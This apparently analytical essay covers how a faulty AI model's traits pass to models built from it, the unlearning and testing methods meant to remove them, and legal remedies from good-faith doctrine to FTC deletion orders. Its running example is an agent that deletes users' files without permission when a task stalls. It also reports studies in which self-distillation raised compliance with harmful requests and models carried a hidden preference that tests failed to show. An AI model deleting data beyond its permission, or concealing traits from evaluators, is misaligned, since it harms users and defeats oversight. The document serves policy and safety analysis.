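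Traits grew much more reliably when each version continued from the previous version's weights. In these experiments, Roe and colleagues used preference training that favoured the latest version's replies over the original model's. Some traits kept strengthening until they reached an extreme, while the models stayed fairly coherent. Restarting from the original model each time mostly prevented this. If B's developer updates B every month from the previous month's weights, those updates shouldn't count as distance from A and may even strengthen the traits B inherited.

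Repeated distillation can also introduce a defect that the original model lacked, so a safe original is not enough to show that later models are safe. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) studied repeated self-distillation, in which each updated model teaches the next round. The models began by answering safely, and the extra information given to the teacher was harmless, but compliance with harmful requests rose from 26% to 94% in one model and from 31% to 97% in another. Their performance in mathematics and instruction-following stayed intact. Randomly chosen harmless prompts did not have this effect in early trials, so self-distillation does not always cause it.

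### A theory of repeated distillation

Du, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Safety Trade-off in AI Distillation*, offer a mathematical account of why the share kept may vary. Their theory, published in August, concerns a useful ability: telling hazardous requests from ordinary ones. If $R$ is the probability that a model answers an ordinary request and $S$ the probability that it refuses a hazardous one, they measure the ability by

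$$K = \ln\frac{R}{1-R} + \ln\frac{S}{1-S}.$$

A model that answers 95% of ordinary requests and refuses 95% of hazardous ones has a $K$ of about 5.9. A model with a $K$ of zero refuses hazardous requests no more often than ordinary ones.

Two processes change $K$ from one generation to the next. Each student starts with a smaller value than its teacher, because it is a smaller model, and imitating the teacher then restores some of the loss. For models with no overall leaning towards answering or refusing, the equation simplifies to

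$$\frac{dK}{dl} = -aK + 4\gamma\tanh\frac{K}{4},$$

where $l$ is the generation, $a$ is the share of the ability that a student lacks before it learns from its teacher, and $\gamma$ is the strength of the imitation.

Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.1. If $a$ is 0.12, the loss always exceeds what imitation restores, and $K$ gradually falls to zero. If $a$ is 0.08, $K$ settles at about 3.55, where the model answers about 86% of ordinary requests and refuses about 86% of hazardous ones. A modest difference in how much smaller each student is can therefore determine whether the ability survives.

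The theory also covers students that strongly favour answering or refusing before they learn from a teacher. In that case, the ability may survive only if the first model's $K$ was above a threshold. Two chains with identical training could then differ in whether they keep the ability, because their first models had different values of $K$.

When the ability does fade, it fades more slowly in later students. With $a$ at 0.12 and a starting $K$ of 5.9, the first student keeps about 94% of its teacher's ability, and much later students keep nearly 98% of what their teachers had. Vo and colleagues observed a similar slowdown, although they measured a fondness for owls rather than an ability.

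Fading increases the risk here, because the trait being lost is caution. Suppose A usually recognises when a deletion would be harmful and gets it wrong only when a task stalls. A chain of progressively smaller students might lose that judgement, and the last one could delete files more often than A does. A rule that stopped requiring tests after enough generations would then exempt the most dangerous model in the chain.

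The formula for $K$ fits published data from a model whose developers varied how readily it refused, but the predictions about successive generations are untested. *Information-Theoretic Reliability-Safety Bounds and Finite-Alignment Dynamics in AI Knowledge Distillation* (Yi, Cai and colleagues, October 2026) extends the theory to imitation of any strength and proves that a model's hidden layers limit how high $K$ can go. If those layers hardly distinguish hazardous requests from ordinary ones, the model can't be both helpful and safe. A developer who shrinks a student too far may therefore be unable to make it both by adjusting how readily it refuses.

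### Rebuilding from clean sources

The surest way to remove A's influence from a model is to rebuild the model without A. B's developer could return to A's base model, which never had the fault, and repeat the fine-tuning there. With the figures used earlier for the EU's computing threshold, that would take only one fifty-thousandth of the computing that went into A. The new B would not be a descendant of A, but it would lack the agent skills that A's fine-tuning had added, so the developer would need to get those elsewhere.

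A rebuild costs far more if the problem lies in the base model, for example because its developer trained it on pirated books or detailed weapons research. The developer then has to find that material in the original training data, remove it and retrain the model. Everyone downstream has to wait for the new base model or switch to another one.

### Machine unlearning and why it often fails

Unlearning is cheaper because it starts from the existing model. The developer collects examples of what the model should keep and what it should forget. One common method then continues training with the loss

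$$\mathcal{L} = L_{\text{keep}} - L_{\text{forget}},$$

which improves the model's predictions on the first set and worsens them on the second. The treated model may seem to have lost the ability completely, yet a few steps of fine-tuning can bring it back.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, used two languages to show why. They trained one small model on English and Korean text and another, of the same design, on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model until their outputs were almost indistinguishable, so the bilingual model appeared to have lost its Korean. But when they fine-tuned both models on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster, which suggests that its weights still held much of its earlier ability.

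A third model started from random weights and learned to imitate the same English-only outputs. It was about as slow to learn Korean as the English-only model. This suggested suppressing the unwanted ability in the existing model, then distilling the result into a student with random weights. The student learns what the teacher still does and has no old weights in which the suppressed ability could survive.

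The researchers tested this with three unlearning methods on Korean and arithmetic. In arithmetic, they tried to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. The new students relearned the removed skills much more slowly than models that had only gone through unlearning. In some cases they were nearly as slow as models trained from scratch on filtered data.

Distillation gave less protection when the initial unlearning was worse. In arithmetic, the best unlearning method left the teacher with 80% accuracy on the skills it should keep and 1.3% on those it should lose, while the worst left it with 62% and 6.8%.

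### The cost of making removal last

Training a student from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the treated model and repairing it. They called the method UNDO. The student's starting weights are

$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{treated}} + \alpha\beta N,$$

where $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its size and $\alpha$ sets how much of the old model the developer erases. The damaged student then learns from the treated model until it has recovered at least 95% of the teacher's performance on the skills to be kept, or until it has gone through the original training data once. A higher $\alpha$ makes removal more durable but takes more computing.

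At UNDO's strongest setting, the treated model resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data. UNDO used 60 to 80% as much compute as retraining and required labels for only 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering would have required checking all of it. For a large base model, the reduced labelling may matter more than the reduced compute.

UNDO worked less well on a real model. The researchers used it to remove hazardous knowledge of biology and hacking from Google's Gemma-2-2B. The knowledge was harder to restore than after ordinary unlearning, but the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 4.88% on average. Some other methods balanced resistance to relearning and general knowledge about as well. The researchers suspect they trained the student too little, since they used only 0.015% as much text as was in the original training set.

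Distillation can clean a model, even though it might also have passed A's fault to C, because the two cases differ. C started from the same base model as A, which is when hidden traits pass most easily, and nobody had treated A before it taught C. Lee and colleagues suppressed the ability first and then distilled the model into a student with new weights. A student with a low $\alpha$ keeps much of the old model, which would explain why it is less well protected.

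Their study also removed abilities, whereas A's problem is a habit. A useful agent has to know how to delete files, so A's developer can't just remove that ability. The developer would have to train A to ask first and then distil the corrected model, and the study did not test whether such a change lasts through distillation. Tang and Yen's experiments give some reason for caution, because an attitude to harm passed between unrelated models through answers to science questions. If the correction only partly worked, the new student could learn what was left of the habit.

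The treatment also doesn't change a model's ancestry. If the problem with A is that it was trained on pirated data, a student distilled from a treated copy of A has still learned from A, so its developer would have to rely on Mukherjee and Chang's purged-taint defence.

### What a clearance test should contain

If B's developer says it has removed the fault, the developer and the reviewer should agree, before any testing, on the tasks, the number of trials, what counts as a failure and how many failures are allowed. Otherwise the developer could keep testing until it got a good result. A model with a 1% deletion rate has a 5% chance of passing a test of 300 stalled tasks without a failure. If the developer could take the test ten times, with new tasks each time, and report only the best result, that chance would rise to about 40%.

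The reviewer should give the same tasks to the untreated B. If the untreated model doesn't delete anything either, the tasks are too easy to expose the fault, and a clean result for the treated model doesn't show that the treatment worked. Vo and colleagues made a similar check. When they removed the system prompt, their tenth-generation students never named the owl in 180 replies, but the original owl-loving models still did so in 75 to 87% of theirs. The test could therefore detect the preference without the prompt, and the students had stopped expressing it.

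The students had not lost it, though, because with the usual system prompt they named the owl in about a fifth of their replies. The reviewer therefore needs to test B in situations its developer did not prepare it for, including different system prompts, unfamiliar tools, longer jobs and new reasons for a task to stall, such as an expired password instead of a full disk.

Internal probes can reveal what behaviour hides. Vo and colleagues measured how far a student's activations had moved from the original model's in the direction that the owl-loving models had taken:

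$$p = \hat{v} \cdot (h_{\text{student}} - h_{\text{original}}),$$

where $h$ stands for a model's activations on a prompt and $\hat{v}$ is a direction of length 1. To avoid building the answer into the measurement, they calculated the direction for each chain from the first models of the other two. The result stayed positive on all 20 test prompts even without the system prompt, while a control chain with no owl preference scored close to zero.

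To test whether the difference had any effect, they took the average change in activations between the original model and each tenth-generation student, and added it to the original model at high strength. The original model, which had never named an owl, then did so in 19% of replies without a system prompt. The students evidently still carried something that could produce the preference, although they did not express it in that setting.

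For B, the reviewer could calculate the direction from the difference between A and its base model on stalled tasks. That requires access to A, so a regulator that withdraws A should keep a copy for testing. The test also needs controls, because in the owl study a direction unrelated to owls gave positive readings too. As with other internal traces, a positive reading alone shouldn't be enough to fail B.

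If customers will be able to fine-tune B, the reviewer should also check whether fine-tuning brings the fault back. Lee and colleagues' method is well suited to this: the reviewer fine-tunes a clean model and a copy of the treated B on the same data, including a few examples of reckless deletion, and compares how quickly each learns the behavior. If B learns it much faster, its developer has probably suppressed the fault without removing it. The reviewer should try several learning rates and judge B by the worst result, as Lee and colleagues did.

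If a developer wants its removal method approved so that it can treat future versions without a full review each time, it should repeat the whole treatment several times with different random seeds and report every run. Models that look identical in a test can have very different effects on their students. Vo and colleagues trained eight owl-loving models that differed only in their seeds. All eight named the owl every time, but the share of their number lists that passed the filter ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%, which largely determined how much training data the next generation would get.

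### How many trials are enough

Suppose the treated B goes through 300 independent stalled tasks and deletes nothing. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with this result is the rate $p$ at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.01.$$

The reviewer can therefore be 95% confident that B fails in at most about 1% of such tasks. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a quick approximation of this limit. Vo and colleagues give a slightly higher limit of 1.3% for the original model's 300 replies without an owl, which matches the result of a common two-sided method.

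Whether 1% is good enough depends on how people will use B. If B's customers run into 1,000 stalled tasks a day, a 1% rate would mean ten deletions a day. As with E, supporting a limit of 0.1% would take about 3,000 tasks. If the agreed rule allows one failure, the reviewer needs about 470 tasks instead of 300 to support the 1% limit.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. If a reviewer writes 20 stalled tasks and runs each one 15 times, the 300 trials cover only 20 situations. In the owl study, the tenth-generation students named the owl on only six to nine of the 20 prompts, so a model's behavior can depend heavily on the prompt. In the worst case, B would behave the same way every time it saw a given task. The 300 trials would then give no more information than 20, and the upper limit would be about 14%. To avoid this, the reviewer should write 300 different tasks.

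## Judge a developer who did not know

B's developer may have downloaded A's weights a year before testers found that A deletes files. D's developer may have bought its training data from a vendor that never mentioned A. Restricting their models can seem unfair if neither company had reason to suspect a problem. American courts apply the good-faith exception when police officers similarly had no reason to suspect a problem. The Supreme Court developed this exception in three main cases.

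### Leon, Evans and Herring

In *United States v. Leon* (1984), an informant of unproven reliability told police in Burbank, California, that two people were selling drugs from their home. Officers watched several addresses, an experienced investigator applied for a warrant, prosecutors reviewed his application and a judge approved it. The searches turned up large quantities of drugs. Lower courts then held that the application had not given the judge enough grounds to issue the warrant, and excluded part of the evidence.

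The U.S. Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three. Justice White reasoned that the exclusionary rule exists to deter police misconduct, but the mistake here was the judge's. Judges have no stake in whether a prosecution succeeds, so excluding the evidence would hardly change how they review warrants. Excluding it wouldn't improve the officers' conduct either, because they had reasonably relied on the warrant. White's test is objective, so sincerity does not excuse an officer who should have known better. The exception also doesn't protect officers who mislead the judge, or who get a warrant on flimsy grounds and leave the search to colleagues who don't know how they got it.

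Justice Brennan replied in dissent that the majority had considered only individual officers, while excluding evidence also gives police departments a reason to train their officers and check their warrants. He warned that the exception would "put a premium on police ignorance of the law". Justice Blackmun voted with the majority but called its judgment about deterrence provisional. He wrote that the Court would have to reconsider if the exception made the police less careful.

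In *Arizona v. Evans* (1995), police relied on an arrest warrant that a court had cancelled 17 days earlier, apparently because no court clerk had told the sheriff's office. A Phoenix officer stopped Isaac Evans for a traffic violation and arrested him when the patrol car's computer showed the warrant. Police then found marijuana in his car. The Supreme Court allowed the evidence by seven votes to two, reasoning that clerks, like judges, are not part of the police and have no stake in convictions.

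Justice O'Connor agreed but added that the police may not rely on such systems "blindly". She wrote that it would be unreasonable to trust records that nobody checks and that routinely lead to false arrests. Justice Stevens, dissenting, thought that excluding the evidence should put pressure on the government as a whole to train its staff. He also doubted that the error was rare. The chief clerk had testified that it happened once every three or four years, but then said that a search of the files after Evans's arrest had found three more cases.

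In *Herring v. United States* (2009), the police themselves kept the faulty record. An investigator in Coffee County, Alabama, asked whether Bennie Dean Herring had any outstanding warrants, and a clerk in neighbouring Dale County found one in her database. Officers arrested Herring and found methamphetamine and a pistol. When the clerk looked for the paper copy, she learned that the warrant had been invalid for five months. She reported the mistake within 15 minutes, but officers had already searched him.

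The Court allowed the evidence by five votes to four. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that courts should exclude evidence only if the police conduct was deliberate enough for exclusion to deter it, and blameworthy enough to justify letting guilty people go free. One careless omission did not meet that test, though reckless record-keeping would and repeated errors might. According to the *Harvard Law Review*'s note on *Herring v. United States* (2009), the appeals court had also reasoned that excluding evidence in Coffee County was unlikely to prevent mistakes in Dale County.

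Justice Ginsburg answered in dissent that people take more care when they are liable for negligence. Dale County clearly could have done better, since staff updated the database by hand and did not routinely check it. Justice Breyer wanted courts to exclude evidence whenever the police had made the record-keeping error. He thought judges would find that rule easier to apply than measuring how blameworthy the police had been.

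### Whether restricting an innocent developer deters anyone

If nobody knew about A's fault when B's developer downloaded the weights, and reasonable tests would not have revealed it, restricting B can't teach the developer to be more careful. White's reasoning therefore supports not fining that developer. The same reasoning applies if A's fault is that it was trained on pirated data and B's developer had no way to find out.

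The reasoning is less convincing for purchased data. A court clerk loses nothing when a drug prosecution fails, but a data vendor loses customers if regulators keep restricting models trained on its products. Those customers would ask which model wrote the data and might pay more for data with a documented source. Restricting innocent buyers can therefore influence a vendor that the regulator can't reach directly, much as Brennan and Ginsburg expected exclusion to influence whole police departments. The effect would be smaller for free weights uploaded anonymously, because the uploader has no sales to lose.

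Timing also limits the comparison with police searches. Officers had finished searching Herring when the correction arrived, but B keeps working after its developer learns about A. The developer's ignorance can excuse only the deletions B made before that point.

### Product recalls do not depend on fault

In the earlier example, B deleted files about ten times a day. Its customers lose those files whether its developer was reckless or blameless.

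Product-safety law already treats whether a product is dangerous separately from whether its maker is to blame. An American carmaker that learns of a safety defect must notify owners and normally repair the cars for free, even if it took every reasonable care and a supplier made the defective part. After some airbag inflators made by the Japanese company Takata exploded and sprayed metal fragments at drivers and passengers, carmakers had to recall tens of millions of cars in the United States. The recalls covered cars that contained a suspect inflator, regardless of what their makers had known.

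The Takata recalls also show how ancestry and testing can be used together. Regulators treated some Takata inflators differently from others. They gave the company until the end of 2019 to prove the safety of inflators with a drying agent, which was expected to make them more stable. B's developer would be in a similar position under the rebuttable presumption proposed earlier.

A garage can replace an inflator, but nobody can remove A's weights from B and leave the rest working. B's developer can still reduce the danger quickly by changing the surrounding software to require permission before any deletion. Recalls also depend on records of which cars contain which parts, and few model developers keep comparable records.

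Fault still matters in deciding who pays. A carmaker can try to recover its expenses from the supplier, but B's developer may have nobody to sue, because open-weight licences commonly disclaim liability for defects.

### The European opinion on unlawfully trained models

European data-protection law gives the closest existing answer to what an innocent developer owes. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to have a legal basis, such as consent, for using personal data. The Irish regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, what should happen to a model whose developer had broken that rule. The board replied in December 2024 with *Opinion 28/2024*. The board expects regulators to give its reasoning great weight but to decide each case on the facts.

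Much depends on whether the model still contains personal data. The EDPB says that training can leave such data "absorbed" in a model's weights even if nobody designed the model to reveal it. It considers a model anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance that someone could extract a person's data from the weights or get it through prompts, by any means people are reasonably likely to try.

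Suppose a company trained A on personal data without a legal basis, A retains some of the data, and the company then sells access to A. If a regulator orders the company to delete the data, the company can't keep using that data inside A. Without such an order, the regulator has to judge how far the original breach affects the later use. If the company relies on "legitimate interest", a legal basis that weighs its purpose against the rights of the people concerned, the regulator should take the unlawful training into account.

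If another company deploys A, that company is responsible for ensuring that its own use is lawful. The EDPB tells regulators to consider whether the company appropriately assessed how A was developed. The company should have asked where the data came from, including whether it came from a data breach, and whether a regulator or court had found the training unlawful. After such a finding, the EDPB writes, the company "could not ignore" the problem. Its checks should be more thorough if its use of A poses a greater risk to the people whose data trained the model.

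Some high-risk AI systems come with a declaration that they comply with EU data-protection law. A regulator may take the declaration into account, but it does not prove compliance. The regulator should also consider how serious the original breach was, whether A has filters against revealing personal data, and whether the second company can remove them.

The outcome changes if A's developer anonymises the model before anyone deploys it. If running A then involves no personal data, the GDPR does not apply to its operation, and the earlier breach should not affect its use by either company. Personal data that customers later type into A is still subject to the GDPR, but the breach during training does not make processing it unlawful. The regulator can still act against the developer over the original training. It should also ask for evidence that A is anonymous, such as design records and tests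 in which people try to make the model repeat its training data.

The board's answer therefore depends heavily on what the model contains. A company that makes every check can still have to justify using the personal data inside A, but even a company that knows about the breach may use a properly anonymised version. Italian law is stricter and closer to the exclusionary rule. The EDPB notes that Italy's data-protection code bars the use of data processed in breach of the rules.

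None of the three scenarios mentions fine-tuning or distillation. B contains A's weights, so its developer should probably make the same checks as a company that deploys A unchanged. D has none of A's weights and would raise this problem only if A's answers had passed personal data on to it. A regulator could check D for that data with the tests for anonymity.

The Irish regulator, the DPC, is the lead European supervisor for the large technology companies based in Ireland. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) says that after the opinion the DPC kept regulating how those companies train generative models, in cooperation with other European authorities. That work concerns companies that train large models, so it gives little guidance on how much a smaller company should check before building on one. The EDPB has also drafted guidelines on web scraping, which were open for comment until 30 October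 2026. According to Europrivacy, a company that scrapes especially sensitive data, such as health information, needs both an ordinary legal basis and a special exception. Someone building on a model should therefore ask whether its developer scraped such data.

### What to check before building on a model

A developer can adapt the EDPB's checks to other faults. As under the opinion, the effort should match the risk: an agent that can edit customers' databases deserves more checking than a chatbot that suggests recipes. Before it starts, the developer should:

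- identify the exact version of the model and, as far as possible, the models it came from;
- search for court rulings, regulators' decisions and incident reports about any of them;
- ask every data vendor which models wrote the data, when, how the vendor obtained the outputs and what it filtered out;
- test the starting model in the situations its customers will meet, including stalled tasks.

A developer who ran these checks would still have missed a fault that nobody had discovered and that ordinary tests did not detect. Having run them would show that the developer's ignorance was reasonable, as White's objective test requires.

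The developer should keep dated copies of its searches, the vendors' answers and the test results. It should also record the hash of the weights it started from, keep each data set separate and labelled by source, and save the training recipe. If a regulator later restricts A, the developer can find A's outputs and rebuild the model without them. Finally, it needs a list of the customers and developers who received its model so it can warn them.

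### What changes when notice arrives

A useful notice identifies the restricted model by its hash, gives the reason for the restriction and describes the conditions in which the fault appears. B's developer can start testing right away if the notice says that A deletes files when a task stalls, but learns very little if it says only that A is unsafe.

From that day, B's developer can no longer claim ignorance about what it does next. If the notice concerns deletions, it should:

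1. block deletions, or require a person to approve them;
2. stop making new models from A or B, and pause new releases of B;
3. preserve its training records and a copy of B for testing;
4. warn customers and anyone who has built on B, and pass on the notice;
5. run the stalled-task tests and report the results.

The order can differ if the problem with A is pirated training data. Customers are in no immediate danger, so preserving records and tracing A's contribution matter more than switching anything off within hours. If A's developer has to erase personal data, the GDPR may also require it to tell the companies that received the data from it.

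Many people download weights without leaving a contact address, so direct notice won't reach everyone. A regulator could publish restrictions in a searchable register, and platforms such as Hugging Face could forward them to accounts that had downloaded the model. A developer that sells a model could reasonably be expected to check the register before each release. If nobody removes a lifted restriction, as happened with the recalled warrant in *Herring*, or someone enters the wrong hash, careful developers will act on the mistake. The regulator should audit its entries and give developers a quick way to correct them.

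### Signs of wilful ignorance

If not knowing always protected developers, some would avoid finding out. American patent law treats someone as knowing a fact if they believed it was probably true and deliberately avoided confirming it. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a company had copied a rival's deep fryer, then asked a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The Supreme Court treated the company as if it had known about the rival's patent.

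Buying training data from a vendor that won't name the generating model can be a sign of the same thing. The vendor may have a legitimate reason for secrecy, such as protecting its methods from competitors. But it could still disclose the model in confidence to an independent auditor, and a buyer that never asks for this has a weaker excuse. The case against the buyer grows stronger if:

- the price is far too low for the claimed source, as when a vendor charges 50 cents for "expert-written" solutions that would cost $50 each to commission;
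- the answers mention another company's model by name, or someone has searched for such mentions and deleted them;
- employees raised concerns and managers told them not to put questions in writing;
- the buyer refused a cheap check, such as sending a sample to a provider that could look for its own watermark.

Any one of these signs may have an innocent explanation. A low price might reflect a clearance sale, and developers often delete model names to stop their own model from misidentifying itself. A pattern, such as a company buying ten undocumented data sets in a year, is harder to explain. It resembles the repeated carelessness that Roberts said might justify exclusion, even if nobody can prove what the company suspected about any one purchase.

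A company also should not gain protection by dividing the work. If one team arranges the distillation of A through a vendor and another trains D without knowing where the data came from, the second team's ignorance should not protect the company. This follows from White's warning about officers who rely on uninformed colleagues.

A small developer may be unable to make a large vendor say where its data came from. It can still choose another supplier, or use the data and treat its origin as unknown. If it uses the data, it should test its model more widely, because it doesn't know which earlier model's faults to look for.

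## Choose the restriction that fits the descendant

A developer who could not have known about the fault in A may not deserve a fine, but its model may still need a restriction. There are several options between leaving the model alone and destroying it.

| Restriction | What it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Harm to users who would take precautions if they knew | Very little, but users who ignore it remain at risk |
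| Re-evaluation | Long-term use of a model whose fault the tests can detect | The tests, plus any harm before the results arrive |
| Limited access | The riskiest uses, such as deleting files without approval | Slower work and fewer features |
| Time-limited ban | Profit from a head start, or use before a repair is ready | Users lose the model for that period |
| Retraining | Continued reliance on the ancestor | Anything from a short fine-tuning run to a new base model |
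| Withdrawal | Further use through the developer's own service | All the model's usefulness until the regulator lifts the order |
| Deletion | Any later use of the developer's copies, including to train new models | The model's whole value, permanently, and possibly evidence |

The order is only approximate. Retraining B from A's base model might cost B's developer less than a six-month ban. Customers lose access whether a model is withdrawn or deleted, but a developer can still use a withdrawn model to write training data for its next one. Deletion prevents that, but it can't be undone if it turns out to be a mistake.

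Product regulators already choose from a range like this. In a Jotwell review, the law professor Margot Kaminski cites Christina Lee's point that recalls range from warning labels and minor repairs to halting production and refunding buyers. For B, a regulator could send a notice on the first day, require approval for deletions within the week and order tests within a month. It would withdraw B only if B failed the tests.

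### The Federal Trade Commission's deletion orders

Most experience with deletion comes from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). *The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) traces the practice to a 2019 order against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested the data of tens of millions of Facebook users.

The FTC's 2021 settlement with Everalbum set the pattern. Its *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave the company 90 days to destroy any model or algorithm developed "in whole or in part using" face images and other biometric information from users of its Ever app. The company had to confirm the destruction under penalty of perjury, but it could keep material the law required it to preserve, such as evidence for a lawsuit. According to the law firm Mintz, the company, by then renamed Paravision, reported in January 2022 that it had deleted the models.

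Similar orders followed against the diet company Weight Watchers, the camera maker Ring and the education company Edmodo. In December 2023, the FTC announced a settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which it accused of using a facial-recognition system that wrongly identified customers as criminals. The FTC's *Decision and Order* combined several restrictions from the table:

- Rite Aid could not use facial recognition in its shops or online for five years.
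- It had 45 days to delete the photos and videos it had used, and "any data, models, or algorithms derived in whole or in part therefrom".
- Within 60 days, it had to identify every outside recipient of this material except government bodies, instruct them to delete it too, and demand written confirmation.
- Before using any similar biometric system later, it had to assess the risks in writing, and repeat the assessment at least once a year.

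Kaminski reports Lee's view that the FTC has really been using two remedies that work in the same way. One takes away the benefit of unlawfully obtained data, as in Everalbum. The other, closer to a product recall, removes a system that harms people, as in Rite Aid. These remedies correspond to two of the grounds for restricting A.

Belkadi and Jasserand (2023), in *From Algorithmic Destruction to Algorithmic Imprint*, compare the early orders to the "fruit of the poisonous tree" doctrine. They found no sign that the FTC had ordered deletion on the grounds that the models still contained traces of personal data. The FTC's approach differs from the European data-protection opinion, under which a properly anonymised model can escape the consequences of unlawful training.

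### Whether the orders cover student models

Suppose Everalbum had used its face-recognition model to label public photographs, then trained a student model on the labels. None of the users' photos would be in the student's training data. Everalbum could argue that it had not developed the student "using" those photos, but the FTC could answer that it had done so in part, because the photos had helped train the original model.

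The Rite Aid wording favours the FTC more clearly because it covers derived data as well as derived models. The labels would be data derived from the photos, so a student model trained on them would also be derived in part from the photos. If A's developer had made B, C, D and E itself and faced an order with this wording, it would probably have to delete all four. Even a merge with a 1% share of A would be derived "in part" from A.

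No court has ruled on either reading, because the companies settled. In any case, each order binds only the company, its staff and others who act together with it after learning of the order, so an independent developer like D's would not be bound. Rite Aid had to pass on the deletion instruction and send the FTC any replies, but a recipient that refused to delete would not normally have broken the order.

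The FTC has also used a lighter remedy. Wilf-Townsend notes that in a 2023 case about children's voice recordings, the FTC let Amazon keep the models it had already trained but barred it from building or improving models with the recordings it had to delete. An equivalent order for A would stop developers from making new descendants but leave B to E in service.

### A change of approach in 2025 and 2026

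The FTC was still ordering companies to delete models in January 2025, when it finalised orders against the data brokers Mobilewalla and Gravy Analytics. It has become more cautious under its new chairman, Andrew Ferguson. Mondaq's *The FTC Enters New Chapter in Its Approach to Artificial Intelligence* reports that in December 2025 the FTC set aside its order against Rytr, an AI writing tool it had banned from generating customer reviews. Ferguson had dissented from that order a year earlier.

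In March 2026, the FTC settled with the dating site OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group Americas. The FTC alleged that OkCupid had given nearly three million user photos to an outside company in which OkCupid's founders had invested. The settlement bars OkCupid and Match from misrepresenting their privacy practices but does not require them to delete anything. Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, quote FTC commissioner Mark Meador as saying the same day that deletions "are viewed as the more extreme measures", though he added that all options remained available. A $10 million settlement with Disney over children's privacy did not require deletion either.

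The outside company, Clarifai, deleted the photos anyway, although the FTC had not accused it of anything. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* reports that Clarifai certified the deletion to the FTC in April 2026 and told a member of Congress that it had also deleted any models trained on the photos. Clarifai said it had not shared the photos. But it had held them since 2014, long enough to derive other models from its own, and nobody outside the company knows whether any such models are still in use.

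### When deletion is out of proportion

Wilf-Townsend calls the FTC's approach a "no bad bytes" rule, because a company must destroy the whole model if any of the data used to train it was unlawful. He thinks the early orders were probably reasonable, since those companies had built specialised tools largely from the disputed data. But an order with the same wording would require OpenAI to destroy a large language model over one unlawfully used 500-word blog post. He estimates that Shakespeare's complete works would make up about 0.000009% of the text reportedly used to train GPT-4.

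He also worries that developers may pay far more in settlements than the harm they caused. If a claimant who lost $500 has a 1% chance of persuading a court to delete a model worth $1 billion, the threat is worth $10 million to the claimant.

His alternative starts with a rough estimate of the model's value and of the share that comes from the unlawful data. If that data supplied most of the value, deletion is probably appropriate. If not, the court should consider three further matters:

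- Culpability: a developer that knowingly or repeatedly broke the law may deserve a disproportionate penalty, while care and good faith count against one.
- Hardship: the court compares what deletion would cost the developer with the harm to the claimant if the model survives, and considers everyone else who relies on it.
- Alternatives: filters, further fine-tuning, unlearning or a compulsory licence fee might deal with the harm at less cost.

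For hardship, he draws on cases about buildings that cross a property boundary. Courts usually let the building stand and make the builder pay for the land if the builder made an honest mistake, the intrusion is slight, and removal would be very expensive. A hospital that had unknowingly built a diagnostic tool on a descendant of A would have a similar argument. The argument fails if the model keeps revealing someone's private records and nobody can stop it.

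Kaminski objects that estimating how much value came from unlawful data would lead to disputes that "could undo some of the central benefits" of deletion. Regulators adopted deletion partly because they found it hard to put a price on privacy violations or set fines that large companies would notice. If a company can spend years arguing about what each data set contributed, deletion is less of a threat.

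Wilf-Townsend answers that a rough estimate is often enough. A court can see without experts that one novel supplied little of GPT-4's value, or that Cambridge Analytica's tools depended on the Facebook data. This is convincing in such extreme cases but less so for descendants. A's fine-tuning data might be a tiny fraction of all the text A was trained on and still supply nearly everything customers pay for. He acknowledges this difficulty with fine-tuned models and leaves it to the courts.

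Much of the deterrent would remain if the developer bore the burden of proof, as it does under Mukherjee and Chang's copyright rule. A court could assume that the unlawful data supplied most of the model's value until the developer showed otherwise, for instance with an ablation. Delay would then weaken the developer's case, and a company that knowingly broke the law could still lose its model under the culpability factor.

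Private lawsuits also differ from public enforcement because an author who wins a deletion order can sell the developer permission to keep the model. The developer can therefore keep the model if it is worth more to the developer than its deletion is to the author. A public agency can't comfortably sell such permission and doesn't know what the victims would accept, so it has more reason than a private claimant to choose a lighter restriction at the start.

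### Whether weights are infringing copies

As the FTC retreats, copyright suits may become the more likely source of deletion orders. *The New York Times* has asked a court to destroy every OpenAI model that incorporates its articles. American copyright law lets courts order the destruction of infringing copies and also of "articles by means of which" someone could reproduce them. A model that can reproduce an article might therefore qualify even if its weights are not a copy. But the court doesn't have to order destruction, and it must consider whether the injury is irreparable, whether money would be enough, which side would suffer more, and the public interest.

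In November 2025, courts in London and Munich reached opposite results on whether a model's weights were copies. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the photo agency had dropped its claim about the training of Stable Diffusion, which took place outside the United Kingdom, and argued instead that bringing the finished model into the country meant importing an infringing copy. The High Court accepted that something intangible, such as weights, could in principle be an infringing copy, but held that Stable Diffusion was not one because its weights had never stored Getty's photographs. In December, the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on this point.

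A week after the London ruling, the Munich Regional Court decided *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a case brought by a German society that licenses music rights. Simple prompts had made ChatGPT reproduce the lyrics of well-known German songs almost word for word. The court concluded that the models had memorised the lyrics and that storing them in the weights was itself reproduction under German law. OpenAI could appeal against that ruling too.

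The Munich and London courts reached different results partly because the evidence differed. The Munich court had recognisable lyrics as evidence, while the London court was considering a model that did not store the works. But the Munich court was also more willing to treat a work scattered across billions of numbers as a copy. Whether a model counts as a copy affects deletion because English and German law both allow courts to order the destruction of infringing copies.

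Suppose A memorised passages from the pirated books. Under the Munich reasoning, B is probably an infringing copy too, unless its later training erased the passages. E would need testing, because a merge can weaken what each parent learned. C and D would be copies only if A's answers included enough of the passages for them to memorise, or if their base models had learned the passages independently. Under the London reasoning, the claimant would first have to show that the weights store the books. Showing that the books' content influenced the weights would not be enough.

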